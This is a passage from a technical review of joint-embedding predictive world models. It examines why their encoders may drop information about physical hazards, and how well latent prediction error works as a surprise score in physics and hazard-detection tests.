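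Whether an encoder keeps information about a hazard may depend on whether the hazard's consequences appear in the training recordings. If some recordings show wheels slipping after a puddle's sheen comes into view, the sheen helps predict the robot's position. If careful operators steered around every puddle, the sheen may add little to the prediction, because no wheels slipped and the predictor already received the steering as an action. Training on safely made recordings may therefore make the encoder less likely to keep signs of danger.

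Whether an encoder keeps a detail can also depend on unrelated parts of the scene. In another experiment, Levy and colleagues made one pair of images more predictive of each other, and probes became worse at reading a second pair that had not changed. Similarly, a new conveyor belt with a regular rhythm could displace a hazard from the latent of a model trained after the belt was installed.

### Slow features crowd out fast ones

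Researchers noticed the problem with fixed background details, seen in the cyclist example, soon after LeCun proposed the JEPA. In *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, Sobal and colleagues (2022) trained models on short videos of a moving dot and probed the latents for its position. They added background noise that either changed in every frame or stayed fixed within each video. JEPAs ignored the changing noise, but with fixed noise they failed to encode the dot, even after separate tuning for each noise level. Models trained by reconstruction still encoded the dot unless the fixed noise was very bright.

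Sobal and colleagues explain that the model can reduce the whole loss to zero without representing the dot. The encoder copies the background into the latent, and the predictor repeats the latent unchanged. The prediction error is zero because the background stays fixed within a video. The latents also satisfy VICReg, because backgrounds differ between videos and so make the latents varied and uncorrelated. Sobal and colleagues suggested that a model trained on dash-cam videos might likewise focus on cloud patterns instead of the behaviour of other road users, though they did not test this.

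Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *MotionJEPA*, using a simple game in which an agent must jump over a cactus, its only obstacle, while clouds drift past. They trained the encoder with LeWorldModel's method and probed its latents, using an error scale on which 0 means perfect recovery and 1 means no better than guessing the average. After tuning, the error was 0.06 for the clouds and 0.99 for the cactus. The latent had 192 numbers and the game state had only eight, so the latent had ample room for both.

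In the video game Pong, training removed information that an untrained encoder had preserved. The error for the ball's position was 0.14 with random weights and 1.00 after training with default settings, while the error for the scoreboard was close to zero. Tuning reduced the ball's error to 0.16. The bias therefore depends on settings, but bad tuning alone doesn't explain it, because the tuned model still lost the cactus.

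Which features count as slow depends on the interval between frames. Suppose a walking person's position has a correlation of 0.99 between frames a thirtieth of a second apart, and the correlation decays at a constant rate. The prediction error is then 0.02 at that interval and 0.45 at an interval of one second. Encoding the person's position may therefore add much more prediction error in a world model with a longer interval between frames.

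### Perfect prediction without the unstable part

An encoder can also drop a perfectly predictable feature without increasing the loss, as in the example where it kept a halving quantity and dropped a doubling one. That example illustrates Lemma 2 of Toso and colleagues. Their Lemma 1 shows that a controller that uses only the latents can stabilize a linear system as long as every motion that does not decay on its own affects the latents.

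The proof of Lemma 2 constructs its encoder by splitting the state into a part x_u that does not decay by itself and a part x_s that does:

next x_u = A_u x_u + Δ x_s + B_u a

next x_s = A_s x_s + B_s a

Here a is the action, and the matrices describe how each part evolves. The second equation does not contain x_u, so x_s can be predicted without it. The encoder keeps only z = F_s x_s, where F_s is an invertible matrix, and the next latent is exactly

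next z = F_s A_s F_s⁻¹ z + F_s B_s a

The prediction loss is therefore zero. If x_s follows a Gaussian distribution, F_s can rescale it to variance 1 in every direction, which also minimizes SIGReg.

A synthetic system from the same paper gives a case with two variables:

next x_u = 1.25 x_u + a

next x_s = 0.85 x_s + 0.6 a

If x_s has a standard deviation of 0.3, the encoder can output z = x_s / 0.3, and the rule "next z = 0.85 z + 2a" is exact. When the action is zero, x_u grows by 25% each step and never affects z.

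Training need not end in this minimum. In the two-variable case, an encoder that keeps only x_u can predict just as accurately. If x_u is also Gaussian, the two encoders have the same loss, so something other than the loss must determine which one training produces.

The training data can break the tie between x_u and x_s. Toso and colleagues gave x_u an initial standard deviation of only 0.01 in their synthetic recordings, arguing that an operator who avoids failures rarely produces large unstable motions. Suppose the sensor adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to both variables. After rescaling to variance 1, noise makes up half the variance of x_u but only about 0.1 percent of that of x_s. Noise is unpredictable, so encoding x_s now gives a lower loss than encoding x_u.

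Predicting further ahead does not remove the problem. Lutkus and colleagues prove that the loss has minima of this kind no matter how many steps ahead the model must predict latents.

Trained models can do better than the lemma's worst case. On a cart-and-pole task, Toso and colleagues trained models with prediction loss and SIGReg. A linear controller designed from these models failed in all ten trials, but a planner that used the same models to search through action sequences succeeded in all ten. The latents must therefore have kept some information about the falling pole. However, the test was favourable because the encoder received measurements of the cart's and pole's physical state along with the images.

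### Features tied to the agent's own actions

Pathak and colleagues trained their curiosity encoder to infer the agent's actions, a method called inverse dynamics. They point out that such an encoder has no incentive to represent anything those actions do not influence. They wanted this because it kept distractors out of the agent's reward.

In the Pong test by Karmann and colleagues, an encoder trained with latent prediction and inverse dynamics recovered the bats, which the agent controls, almost perfectly (error 0.002), but its errors for the ball and the score were both 1.00. Sobal and colleagues found that inverse dynamics tracked a single dot controlled by the agent well against every background, but failed in a test with three dots, where the agent was no longer the only thing worth encoding.

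The result depends on how the recorded agent behaved. Pendharkar found that inverse dynamics recovered the exogenous bit with 1.00 accuracy when the agent mostly chose the rewarded action, because the bit then helped explain the agent's choices. Recordings of a driver who brakes for pedestrians could similarly train an encoder to retain information about pedestrians, while recordings of random driving would not. Toso and colleagues also use action reconstruction to keep encoders from losing unstable motions, but their guarantee covers only motions that the actions can influence.

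### Invariance taught by altered images

Training on altered copies of an image, called augmentations, rewards an encoder for giving the copies similar latents. Qiao and colleagues note that an encoder can do this either by representing what the copies have in common or by discarding information until the latents match.

Van Assel and colleagues solve the linear version of this training exactly. In the simplest case, where features vary independently, let v be a feature's variance across the dataset and t the variance that the alterations add to it. The solution ranks features by

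v / (v + t)

and keeps as many from the top as the latent has room for. Suppose the shape of objects has v = 1 and t = 0.1, and the brightness of the floor has v = 1 and t = 9 because an engineer randomized the lighting. Shape scores 0.91 and floor brightness 0.10. If oil shows up mainly as a change in floor brightness, the alterations that taught the robot to ignore the lamps have also taught it to ignore the oil.

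Collecting more images of the same kind does not help, because the ratio does not depend on their number. Van Assel and colleagues prove that a linear model trained on enough labelled examples learns to ignore irrelevant features under any fixed choice of alterations. Training without labels achieves this only if the alterations match the irrelevant features closely enough, so the engineer's choice of alterations has to provide some of the information that labels would.

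### Evidence that latent prediction keeps useful structure

Other theoretical work is more favourable to latent prediction. *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features* (Littwin, Saremi and colleagues, 2024) analysed how deep linear networks learn and found that JEPAs are biased towards "high-influence" features. These have large regression coefficients, so a small change in the feature goes with a large change in what the model predicts. This bias would help an encoder keep information about a hazard that strongly and regularly affects what happens next. The result agrees with the traffic-light argument of Levy and colleagues, although the linear analysis assumes that features evolve independently.

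Experiments on photographs suggest the same. Van Assel and colleagues corrupted ImageNet pictures with pixelation, noise and blur, and measured how well a linear probe could classify the main object. From the mildest to the most severe corruption, accuracy fell by an average of 25 percent for MAE, which is trained by reconstruction, compared with 11 percent for DINO and 12 percent for BYOL, which are trained to match latents. A robot with a dirty lens would benefit from that robustness. But the probe was scored only on the labelled object, which usually takes up much of the picture, so the test cannot show whether the same encoders would keep a faint sheen on the floor.

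Reconstruction is also biased, towards features that account for much of the variation in the pixels. In Pendharkar's images, the patch that reconstruction preserved covered 9 of 144 pixels, or about 6 percent. The same share of a 224 by 224 pixel frame would be a 56 by 56 square. A loose bolt covering 5 by 5 pixels would take up 0.05 percent of that frame, and a reconstruction loss would penalise the encoder far less for discarding it.

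These findings are compatible with the failures in toy environments. Latent prediction tends to drop details that are unpredictable and have no predictable effects, including most visual noise and some hazards. It is unknown how many hazards in natural video fit that description. Pendharkar leaves tests on large pretrained models to future work, and Levy and colleagues have not yet measured how strong the effects they describe are in large systems trained on natural data.

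## Must a compressed world model lose something that matters for the future?

In the game with the cactus, the latent had plenty of room for the obstacle, but the trained encoder still left it out. A stronger claim is that every small latent must lose something that matters, however well it is trained. The usual argument for this comes from information theory and relies on the information bottleneck.

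### The bottleneck argument

Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain a quantity is on average:

H(X) = − Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has about 0.08 bits. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the average number of bits by which learning X reduces the uncertainty about Y. It is zero if X and Y are independent, and it cannot exceed the entropy of either.

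Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, looked for a short code T of a signal X that still reveals as much as possible about a second quantity Y. Their code minimizes

I(T; X) − β · I(T; Y)

The first term measures how much information the code keeps about the signal X, the second measures how much it keeps about Y, and β sets the weight on the second term. At β = 0, the best code maps every signal to the same value. As β grows, the code becomes more detailed. In the predictive version of the bottleneck, X is the past and Y is the future.

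In *Predictability, complexity and learning*, Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby define predictive information as the mutual information between past and future. They show that it grows more slowly than the length of a recording, whereas entropy normally grows in proportion to that length. A lamp that is randomly on or off in each frame adds 1,000 bits of entropy over 1,000 frames but no predictive information. Over a long period, most of what a robot's camera records is therefore useless for forecasting, and a good code leaves it out.

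The case against compressed world models includes two further claims. The first is that a latent of fixed size holds so few bits that it must also drop information about the future. The second is that it drops information about hazards first, because hazards are faint or rare.

### How much has to fit

A frame of 150,528 values at 8 bits each takes up 1.2 million bits. LeWorldModel's latent has 192 numbers. Suppose each number has variance 1 and the predictor cannot use differences much below 0.1, a limit that acts like noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each number then carries at most ½ log₂(1 + 1/0.01), or 3.3 bits. The whole latent carries at most about 640 bits, so most of the information in a detailed frame cannot fit.

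Predicting the future may require far less information than a full frame contains. For a ball rolling across an empty floor, position and velocity, just four numbers, allow as good a forecast as a thousand frames would. A summary that keeps all the information the past holds about the future is called a sufficient statistic. The minimal one merges all and only the pasts that lead to the same forecast. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, connect the information bottleneck to groupings of this kind. With such a latent, a safe state and a hazardous one can have the same encoding only if they lead to the same distribution of future observations.

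A latent must lose predictive information when its capacity is below the amount in the observations, and it can lose some even when its capacity is somewhat higher. Suppose a warning light is on or off with equal probability and correctly signals the next crane movement 90 percent of the time. The light gives 0.53 bits of information about the movement, but a code must store the light's full 1 bit to keep all 0.53. Exact minimal sufficient statistics are also rare, as the review *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) points out, so strong compression usually loses a little predictive information.

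Capacity is not the problem in simple scenes. The eight numbers that describe the cactus game need only 80 bits at 10 bits each, well below the 640 bits available.

### The measure of error decides what goes

Rate-distortion theory studies which features a code drops when it is too small to keep them all. It concerns the fewest bits that can describe a signal while keeping the average error below a limit. Kipnis, Eldar and Goldsmith (2018) note in *Analog-to-Digital Compression* that the best possible trade-off depends only on the error criterion, the signal's probability distribution and the number of bits available.

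Take three independent Gaussian features with variances 4, 1 and 0.04, and allow a squared error of 0.25 in each. *Learning to compress and search visual data in large-scale systems* (2019) gives the formula for the bits each feature receives:

bits = max [ 0, ½ log₂( variance / allowed error ) ]

| Feature | Variance | Bits | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck's position | 4 | 2 | 0.25 |
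| Person's position | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Sheen of oil | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |

The sheen gets no bits because guessing its average already gives an error of 0.04, which is within the limit. Engineers call this allocation reverse water-filling. The allowed error is the water level, and *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Gaussian Vector Sources* (2024) describes how features with variance below that level get no bits. The sheen gets bits only when the level falls below 0.04, and by then the truck and the person use 5.6 bits in total.

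Changing the measure of error changes how the bits are allocated. Suppose designers weight squared error in the sheen 100 times as heavily but keep the code at 3 bits. The truck and the sheen now get 1.33 bits each, and the person gets 0.33. The code now records the hazard, with the sheen's error falling from 0.04 to about 0.006, but the errors for the truck and the person each rise from 0.25 to 0.63. Tishby and colleagues saw this dependence on the error measure as the main weakness of rate-distortion theory, and called an arbitrary choice of measure "an arbitrary feature selection".

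In a JEPA, the order in which features are kept depends more on their predictability than on their variance in the image. If a Gaussian feature has a correlation of ρ with its own next value, its current value carries −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits of information about the next one. That is 2.8 bits for a slow pallet truck with a correlation of 0.99, 0.7 bits for a walking person at 0.80, and none for a lamp that changes at random. A tight predictive bottleneck would therefore keep the truck first, even if the lamp were the brightest object in the image.

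### A hazard seen in one frame in a thousand

Rare hazards contribute little to any average. A yes-or-no hazard that appears in one frame in a thousand has an entropy of

0.001 · log₂(1000) + 0.999 · log₂(1/0.999) ≈ 0.0114 bits

per frame. An evenly balanced yes-or-no feature has 1 bit, about 88 times as much. A model that ignores the hazard and always predicts its average value, 0.001, has a mean squared error of only 0.001, compared with 0.25 for a balanced feature. In the one frame where the hazard appears, its presence conveys about 10 bits, but the average spreads these over the other 999 frames.

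By the same arithmetic, recording the hazard adds only 0.0114 bits to I(T; X). If the hazard fully determines some part of the future that nothing else predicts, recording it also adds 0.0114 bits to I(T; Y). The quantity to be minimized then changes by 0.0114 · (1 − β), so it falls whenever β is above 1, no matter how rare the hazard is. If the hazard gives only a quarter as many bits about the future, recording it in full lowers the quantity once β is above 4.

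An exact solution to the bottleneck problem may therefore keep a rare hazard. But training finds approximate solutions from limited recordings, and an improvement this small is easy to miss. SIGReg may also make the hazard harder to keep, because it pushes latent values toward a bell curve, and a latent number that recorded only this hazard would have the same value in 999 frames out of 1,000.

### A JEPA solves a different problem

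In the predictive bottleneck, the target Y is the future as the sensors will record it. In a JEPA, the target is the future latent, so any feature the encoder drops also disappears from the target. *Social-JEPA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that an optimal JEPA encoder is a sufficient statistic for its target. But this guarantee is weak when the encoder also produces the target, because even a completely collapsed latent satisfies it.

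JEPA training does not require as much compression as the bottleneck does. *JEDI* (2026) derives a bottleneck-style objective that rewards information shared by the two latents and penalizes information about the inputs. The JEPA loss is part of this objective, but minimizing that loss alone does not optimize the whole objective. Huang finds that the VJEPA loss is the same whether or not the encoder discards nuisance detail, provided the latent keeps its information about the future latent. A minimal latent can therefore reach the best loss, but so can one that keeps nuisance detail.

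*A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) finds that adding more numbers to the latent helps the model approximate the world but increases the error from learning on a limited sample. In Pendharkar's tests, larger latents barely helped to keep the dropped bit.

### When training recovers the whole state

Some theorems, by contrast, give conditions under which training on latents recovers the entire state of the world. Statisticians call this identifiability. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves such a result for LeJEPA. LeJEPA has no predictor. It pulls the latents of two related observations together and relies on SIGReg to prevent collapse.

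Their theorem assumes that the state consists of N independent Gaussian features with variance 1, and that each one changes according to

next z = ρ z + √(1 − ρ²) · noise

with the same ρ for all features. The latent must have exactly N numbers. Under these conditions, the loss reaches its minimum, 2(1 − ρ)N, only if the latent is a rotation or reflection of the true state.

Replacing a feature in the latent with a nonlinear function of the features raises the loss, because any such function is less predictable than the features themselves. With two features and ρ = 0.95, the loss is 0.20 if the latent holds both. If the encoder drops the second and fills the free space with a rescaled square of the first, the loss rises to about 0.30, because the square has a correlation of only ρ², or about 0.90, between the two observations.

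In simulations that met the assumptions, Klindt and colleagues recovered up to 2,048 features almost perfectly, with a linear readout explaining more than 99.9% of the variance (R² above 0.999). With 4,096 features, R² fell to 0.66, but training on batches of 1,024 examples instead of 256 restored it.

A rotation does not change latent surprise, because it leaves all distances unchanged. Each latent number may then mix several true features, as *DSReg* (2026) points out, but the score does not need them separated. Recovery up to an arbitrary linear map would be a weaker result, because such a map can change distances. If the latent stores a hazard at a hundredth of its normal scale, a linear probe can still read it perfectly if there is no noise, but the hazard's contribution to the squared distance shrinks by a factor of 10,000.

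The theorem gives less comfort once its assumptions fail, and several of them are likely to fail for hazards:

- **Equal speeds.** Suppose one feature has a correlation of 0.99 and another 0.5. The square of the slow feature has a correlation of 0.98, so it is far more predictable than the fast feature and can displace it. VICReg, which checks only variances and correlations, would accept this. SIGReg would penalize it, because the resulting latents lie on a curve.
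- **Enough numbers.** Klindt and colleagues also trained encoders with too few outputs for a state with eight features. With two, four and six outputs, R² was 0.24, 0.49 and 0.74. The encoders did not blur all eight features equally. They kept some intact and lost most of the rest, and what determines the choice is an open question.
- **Gaussian features.** Within the class of worlds that Klindt and colleagues consider, only Gaussian features come with the guarantee. They suggest that many relevant quantities are sums of small effects and so roughly Gaussian. A yes-or-no hazard is not.

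Recordings of purposeful behaviour also break the assumptions. Klindt and colleagues trained encoders on images of a simulated arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles from the Gaussian process in the theorem, R² reached 0.95. When they instead used pairs of successive frames from a trained controller's movements, a linear readout explained 71 percent of the variance in the shoulder angle and none in the wrist angle. With frames eight steps apart, it explained about 80 percent for each joint. The arm and the type of image stayed the same, so the differences came from which positions the recordings contained and how far apart the paired frames were.

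A further theorem bounds the remaining error when training comes close to the minimum, but only on average over all states. If the latent is wrong by three standard deviations in one state in a thousand, the average squared error rises by only 0.009. The bound can therefore be small even when the error is large in the rare states that a warning system is meant to detect.

Later papers relax some of these conditions and keep others. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to features such as directions and joint angles, which lie on spheres or similar surfaces. The regularizer must then push the features toward a matching shape, because forcing an angle into a Gaussian distribution distorts it. The result still requires an observation to determine the state completely, so no theorem of this kind covers a film of oil that the camera cannot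 see.

*I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, 2026) does not require Gaussian features and recovers each feature separately. Its method needs an extra loss term that rewards varied latents, and actions that alter how the features change. For a state with d features, at least 2d + 1 actions must have sufficiently different effects, so eight features require at least 17 actions. No action changes how an exogenous feature evolves, so the theorem does not guarantee recovery of features such as a traffic light or a stranger's forklift.

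### Keeping only what affects the reward

A designer can also decide what a latent should hold by asking what affects the agent's reward. Bisimulation and value equivalence, two criteria from reinforcement learning, make this precise. Bisimulation puts two states in the same group if every action earns the same immediate reward in both and leads to each group with the same probability. Value equivalence is a weaker criterion, which requires the model to match the real environment's expected reward and expected value of the next state for a chosen set of policies and value functions. A state's value is the total reward the agent can expect from there on. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) lists MuZero, which learned to play chess and Go, as a value-equivalent model.

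Value equivalence can hide risk. Suppose one corridor leads to a state worth 5, and another leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0. Both have an expected value of 5, so a value-equivalent model may treat them as the same. Bisimulation distinguishes them because they lead to different groups of equivalent states.

Both criteria can keep hazards that latent prediction tends to drop. For example, a random light that determines which action earns a reward must stay in the latent, even though nobody can forecast it. The hazards they lose depend on what the reward omits. Suppose a robot earns reward only for delivering parcels on time. Oil that makes it slip delays a delivery, so bisimulation separates oily floors from dry ones. But if the robot leaks coolant onto other people's goods and still delivers on time, bisimulation merges it with an intact robot, even if the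 leak is large, in plain view and easy to predict.

Kim describes the belief state, which does not depend on the reward. It is the probability distribution over the hidden states of the world, given everything observed and done so far. An exact belief state is enough to compute the best action for any reward defined on the hidden state, including a leak penalty that engineers add later. Computing an exact belief state requires exact knowledge of how the world changes and how the sensors respond, which learned models only approximate.

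Kim also warns that predicting recorded events does not establish what would happen under other actions. This limits the bottleneck argument too, because the "future" in its formula is the one that follows the recorded actions. Those actions may not include the hard braking that would reveal whether a floor is oily or dry.

### How much of "must" survives

A latent with 192 numbers has to lose most of the detail in a complex frame. Whether it must also lose information about the future depends on how much of that information the scene contains, which is unknown for a busy warehouse with people, vehicles and loose objects. Even if the total is too large, the latent need not discard information about a particular hazard, because encoding a rare yes-or-no hazard takes about a hundredth of a bit per frame and designers can give it priority.

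Engineers can test whether limited capacity caused a particular loss by training the same encoder with labels for the missing feature. Pendharkar's comparison was in effect such a test. With the same architecture, the encoder kept the bit when it was trained with reward labels, so the training objective had caused the loss. Capacity would be the more likely cause if the labelled encoder also lost the feature, or if it kept the feature only by losing something else that mattered.

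## What does latent surprise respond to in controlled tests?

Researchers can find out what affects a surprise score by changing one thing in a video and comparing the scores. Psychologists test infants in a similar way, showing them two nearly identical scenes, one of which breaks a law of physics, and measuring whether the infants look longer at the impossible one. The version for AI models, the violation-of-expectation test, uses prediction error instead of looking time. A model gets a pair of videos right if its error is higher for the impossible video, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50 percent.

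### Favourable results on impossible videos

Garrido and colleagues ran this test on V-JEPA, a video model that learns by predicting the latents of masked parts of natural videos. On IntPhys, a set of simulated scenes in which objects vanish, jump or change shape, V-JEPA got 98 percent of pairs right. It got 66 percent on GRASP, which covers more physical principles, and 62 percent on InfLevel, which uses real footage. VideoMAEv2, a comparable model that predicts pixels, did only slightly better than networks with random weights. Training V-JEPA to predict latents was therefore enough to make the score respond to some violations of physics, without labels or examples of them.

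Latent surprise depended on which physical principle a video violated. On IntPhys, smaller V-JEPA models reached 86 percent accuracy for objects that vanish, compared with 51 percent for untrained networks. On GRASP, they reached 98 percent for objects that stay up without support, compared with 58 percent. The gains for colour constancy, solidity and collisions were not significant. Garrido and colleagues suggest that interactions between objects may be too rare in the training videos for the model to learn them well.

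These tests are easier than a robot's task because each impossible video can be compared with a matching possible one. For vanishing objects on IntPhys, average surprise was 0.008 higher in the impossible videos than in their matches. But average surprise also varied from video to video, with a standard deviation of about 0.014, because some scenes are harder to predict than others. If the scores follow bell curves, an alarm with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would detect only about 14 percent of the impossible videos. Using each video's highest surprise instead of its average separates single videos better. The highest surprise averaged 0.61 for impossible videos and 0.58 for possible ones.

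Some scoring choices that help in a physics test could make an alarm worse. An object entering the picture is hard to predict, so the score spikes even though nothing impossible has happened. On IntPhys, Garrido and colleagues could filter out such spikes by computing the error with several lengths of past video and keeping the lowest value. A robot's alarm might need that spike, because the object could be a person stepping into the aisle. For the other two benchmarks, they chose the length of past video that gave the best accuracy for each principle, which an engineer can't do for a hazard that has not yet occurred.

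### When the colour change is the hazard

Maes and colleagues tested LeWorldModel in three simulated tasks: an agent walking between two rooms, an agent pushing a T-shaped block, and a robot arm moving a cube. Partway through a recording, they either teleported an object to a random position or abruptly changed its colour. Teleportation raised surprise significantly in all three tasks. Colour changes raised it less, and the increase was not statistically significant.

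Maes and colleagues present this as evidence that the model is more sensitive to physical changes than to visual ones. Low sensitivity to colour is useful when colour is irrelevant, but it is a defect when colour carries safety information. For example, a lamp on a machine might turn from green to red when a safety guard opens. On camera, this is an abrupt colour change in a small, stationary object, and it may barely raise the score.

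Researchers disagree on how a model should respond to a sudden colour change. Maes and colleagues used it as a harmless comparison for teleportation, while Garrido and colleagues treated it as a violation, because objects do not normally change colour by themselves. A low surprise score for a colour change therefore counts as a success in the first test and a failure in the second.

Models that predict in latent space can still be sensitive to colour. Maes and colleagues ran the same tests on two other world models: PLDM, which also learns its encoder from the recordings, and DINO-WM, which uses a frozen pretrained encoder. Both responded to colour changes as well as teleportation in the two-room and block-pushing tasks. In the cube task, DINO-WM's score did not rise significantly even when the cube teleported.

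### Harder scenes in IntPhys 2

V-JEPA scored 98 percent on IntPhys, which left little room for improvement. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced a harder benchmark with realistic lighting, moving cameras and objects that stay out of sight for longer. Each scene has four videos. In one scene, a ball rolls down a path that is either clear or blocked by a brick, and it either continues straight or changes direction. Continuing straight is possible only if the path is clear, and changing direction is possible only if it is blocked. A model that always has a higher error for one of the two motions is therefore right for one path and wrong for the other.

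| Model | What it predicts | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Latents | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Latents | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Cosmos | Latents of an autoencoder | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| Humans | – | – | 96.4% | 92.4% |

Cosmos scored 85.4 percent on IntPhys, close to V-JEPA 2, even though its encoder learned to reconstruct images. This complicates the case for JEPAs because it suggests that predicting in a latent space may matter more for the simple scenes than whether the encoder has learned to ignore unpredictable detail.

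On IntPhys 2, the models did little better than guessing, even though Bordes and colleagues ran most of them about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result for the main set. When tested on single videos, as humans were, the models scored near chance. A likely cause is limited memory, since V-JEPA processes only a few seconds of video at a time and an object behind a screen can drop out of that window. These scores date from 2025 and measure how well the models detect violations of physics, not hazards. A robot trained on one narrow task can detect its own failures better, as the cable-plugging robot did with dropped cables.

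More video alone does not seem to close the gap. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) compared four models on IntPhys 2 and found accuracies between 50 and 54 percent. V-JEPA 2, trained on more than 1.7 million hours of video, scored 52 percent, while a V-JEPA model trained on 128 hours of online tutorials scored 54 percent. In the pairs plotted in the paper, surprise rose and fell in much the same way in the possible and the impossible video, so small amounts of noise could determine which average was higher.

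### A ball above a platform or a gap

Accuracy near 50 percent could mean that the score is mostly noise, or that it responds consistently to something other than physics. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) describes an experiment that can distinguish the two. It simulates a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening at the same height. The ball then either stops at that height or keeps falling.

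| | Ball stops | Ball falls on |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible | Impossible |
| Opening | Impossible | Possible |

The ball either stops or falls, and each movement follows the same path over the platform as over the opening. If the score tracks physics, stopping should produce a higher error than falling when the ball is over the opening, and a lower error when it is over the platform. If the score tracks motion, the same movement should produce the higher error in both places.

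Hristov and colleagues rendered 256 versions of the scene, with different cameras, colours and ball sizes. A large V-JEPA 2 model received the first 12 of 48 frames, about one second, and predicted the latents of the other 36. In each version, the first 12 frames were the same whether the ball later stopped or fell, so the predictions were the same too. Any difference in error between the two outcomes therefore came from the latents of the actual later frames.

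The average error between the forecast and the latents was higher when the ball stopped than when it fell, both over the opening and over the platform. Over the opening, where stopping is impossible, the impossible clips had an average error 0.0069 higher than the possible ones, which looks like a correct response to physics. Over the platform, where falling is impossible, their average error was 0.0067 lower. Averaging the two differences gives almost zero, which would hide a strong and consistent response to motion.

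The experiment also shows how such a score would work as an alarm. Hristov and colleagues chose one threshold on 24 separate versions of the scene and applied it unchanged to the 256. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of impossible clips flagged and the share of possible clips not flagged.

| Setting | Possible clips flagged | Impossible clips missed | Balanced accuracy |
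|---|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | 100% | 45.7% | 27.1% |
| Opening | 37.9% | 0.8% | 80.7% |
| Both, with equal weight | 69.0% | 23.2% | 53.9% |

An engineer who tested the alarm only over openings would find that it misses fewer than 1% of impossible events. Over platforms, it sounds every time a ball comes to rest normally and misses almost half of the balls that pass through solid matter. Reversing the alarm so that low scores trigger it would help over platforms but make it fail over openings. Using a different rule for each place would require the robot to know whether something solid is under the ball, which is what the score was supposed to reflect.

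The pattern was the same when Hristov and colleagues shifted the hue of the whole clip, with a balanced accuracy of 52.4 percent. The test is still narrow, covering one type of scene and one model. The platform and the opening also differ in their shadows and what they hide from view. The result shows that a score can respond to motion instead of physics, but not how often this happens in ordinary footage.

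### Frozen frames and dimmed images

Motion alone does not explain the score either. In a separate test, Hristov and colleagues ran a smaller V-JEPA 2 model on 192 videos from Physion++, a benchmark in which objects collide, topple like dominoes or get pushed by water. They cut the videos into 16-frame clips and made frozen versions of each by repeating its first, middle or last frame 16 times. The frozen versions had a higher average error than the originals. In a typical video, about 84 percent of the original clips scored no higher than the average of their frozen versions.

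One possible reason is that perfectly still video is rare in natural footage, so the model has seldom had to predict it. A higher score would be useful if a robot's camera had frozen, but the score can also rise when ordinary footage is nearly still. In an earlier pilot with ten videos, error generally increased with motion (correlation 0.60), yet six of the videos also contained a stretch with almost no motion and a high score. An operator therefore cannot assume from a high score that something has just happened.

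The same model's prediction error fell slightly when the researchers changed the hue of an entire clip or darkened every frame by a fifth. The drop was about a tenth as large as the difference between original and frozen clips. So a change in the picture can make an alarm slightly less likely even if it makes the scene harder for a person to see.

The Physion++ tests give limited evidence about forecasts because the encoder processed all 16 frames together before the predictor received the latents of the earlier ones. Information about the later frames could therefore leak into the forecast. The ball test avoided this problem by giving the predictor only the first 12 frames.

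### Why LeWorldModel does respond to colour

Hristov and colleagues also tested the published version of LeWorldModel and found that colour clearly affected its prediction error. In the block-pushing task, they recoloured the block in the last frame without moving anything, using either the agent's blue or an orange that changed the pixels by nearly the same amount. Blue caused the higher error in 233 of 256 episodes, by an average of 0.49. For comparison, giving the predictor the reverse of the true action raised the error by an average of 0.38.

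This seems to contradict the original finding, but three differences between the experiments can explain it:

- **Significance.** Maes and colleagues did find a rise after colour changes. That it was not significant means only that their test could not distinguish it from chance.
- **The comparison.** Teleporting an object across the scene is a drastic change. Hristov and colleagues compared colour changes with wrong actions that altered the pixels by a similar amount, and by that standard the effect of colour was large.
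- **The colour.** Blue and orange had very different effects, so the result for one recoloured object says little about another colour. Blue may matter because it marks the agent in this task, although the experiment does not establish this.

This is partly reassuring for the warning lamp. The earlier frames and the actions were the same whether the block was blue or orange, so the forecast was too. The difference in the score must therefore have come from the encoder, which evidently keeps some information about colour. Engineers would have to measure whether a particular lamp raises the score enough to trigger an alarm, because that depends on the lamp's colours and size.

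The timing of the lamp's change also matters. When Hristov and colleagues recoloured the block in all four frames instead of only the last, the average gap between blue and orange fell from 0.49 to 0.11, because the predictor had already received the new colour and carried much of it into the forecast. A lamp that turns red in front of the robot may therefore raise the score, while one that was already red when the robot arrived may hardly affect it, even though the machine is equally dangerous in both cases.

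### Whether surprise appears where the violation is

A model can also get a pair right for the wrong reason. The usual score averages the error over the whole picture, so a higher error in the background can outweigh the error at the violation. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked the patches and frames where the possible and impossible videos visibly differ, then compared the models' errors there with the usual average.

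The main example is a small V-JEPA model at an early stage of training on videos from cameras worn by young children. On 150 pairs of simulated videos, measuring error in the region marked around the violation and averaging it over the whole picture gave different answers in 43 cases, or 28.7 percent. In one pair, the impossible video's error was 0.069 higher in the marked region but 0.017 lower when averaged over the whole picture. In another, its average error was 0.0007 higher, which counts as a correct answer, but its error in the marked region was 0.032 lower.

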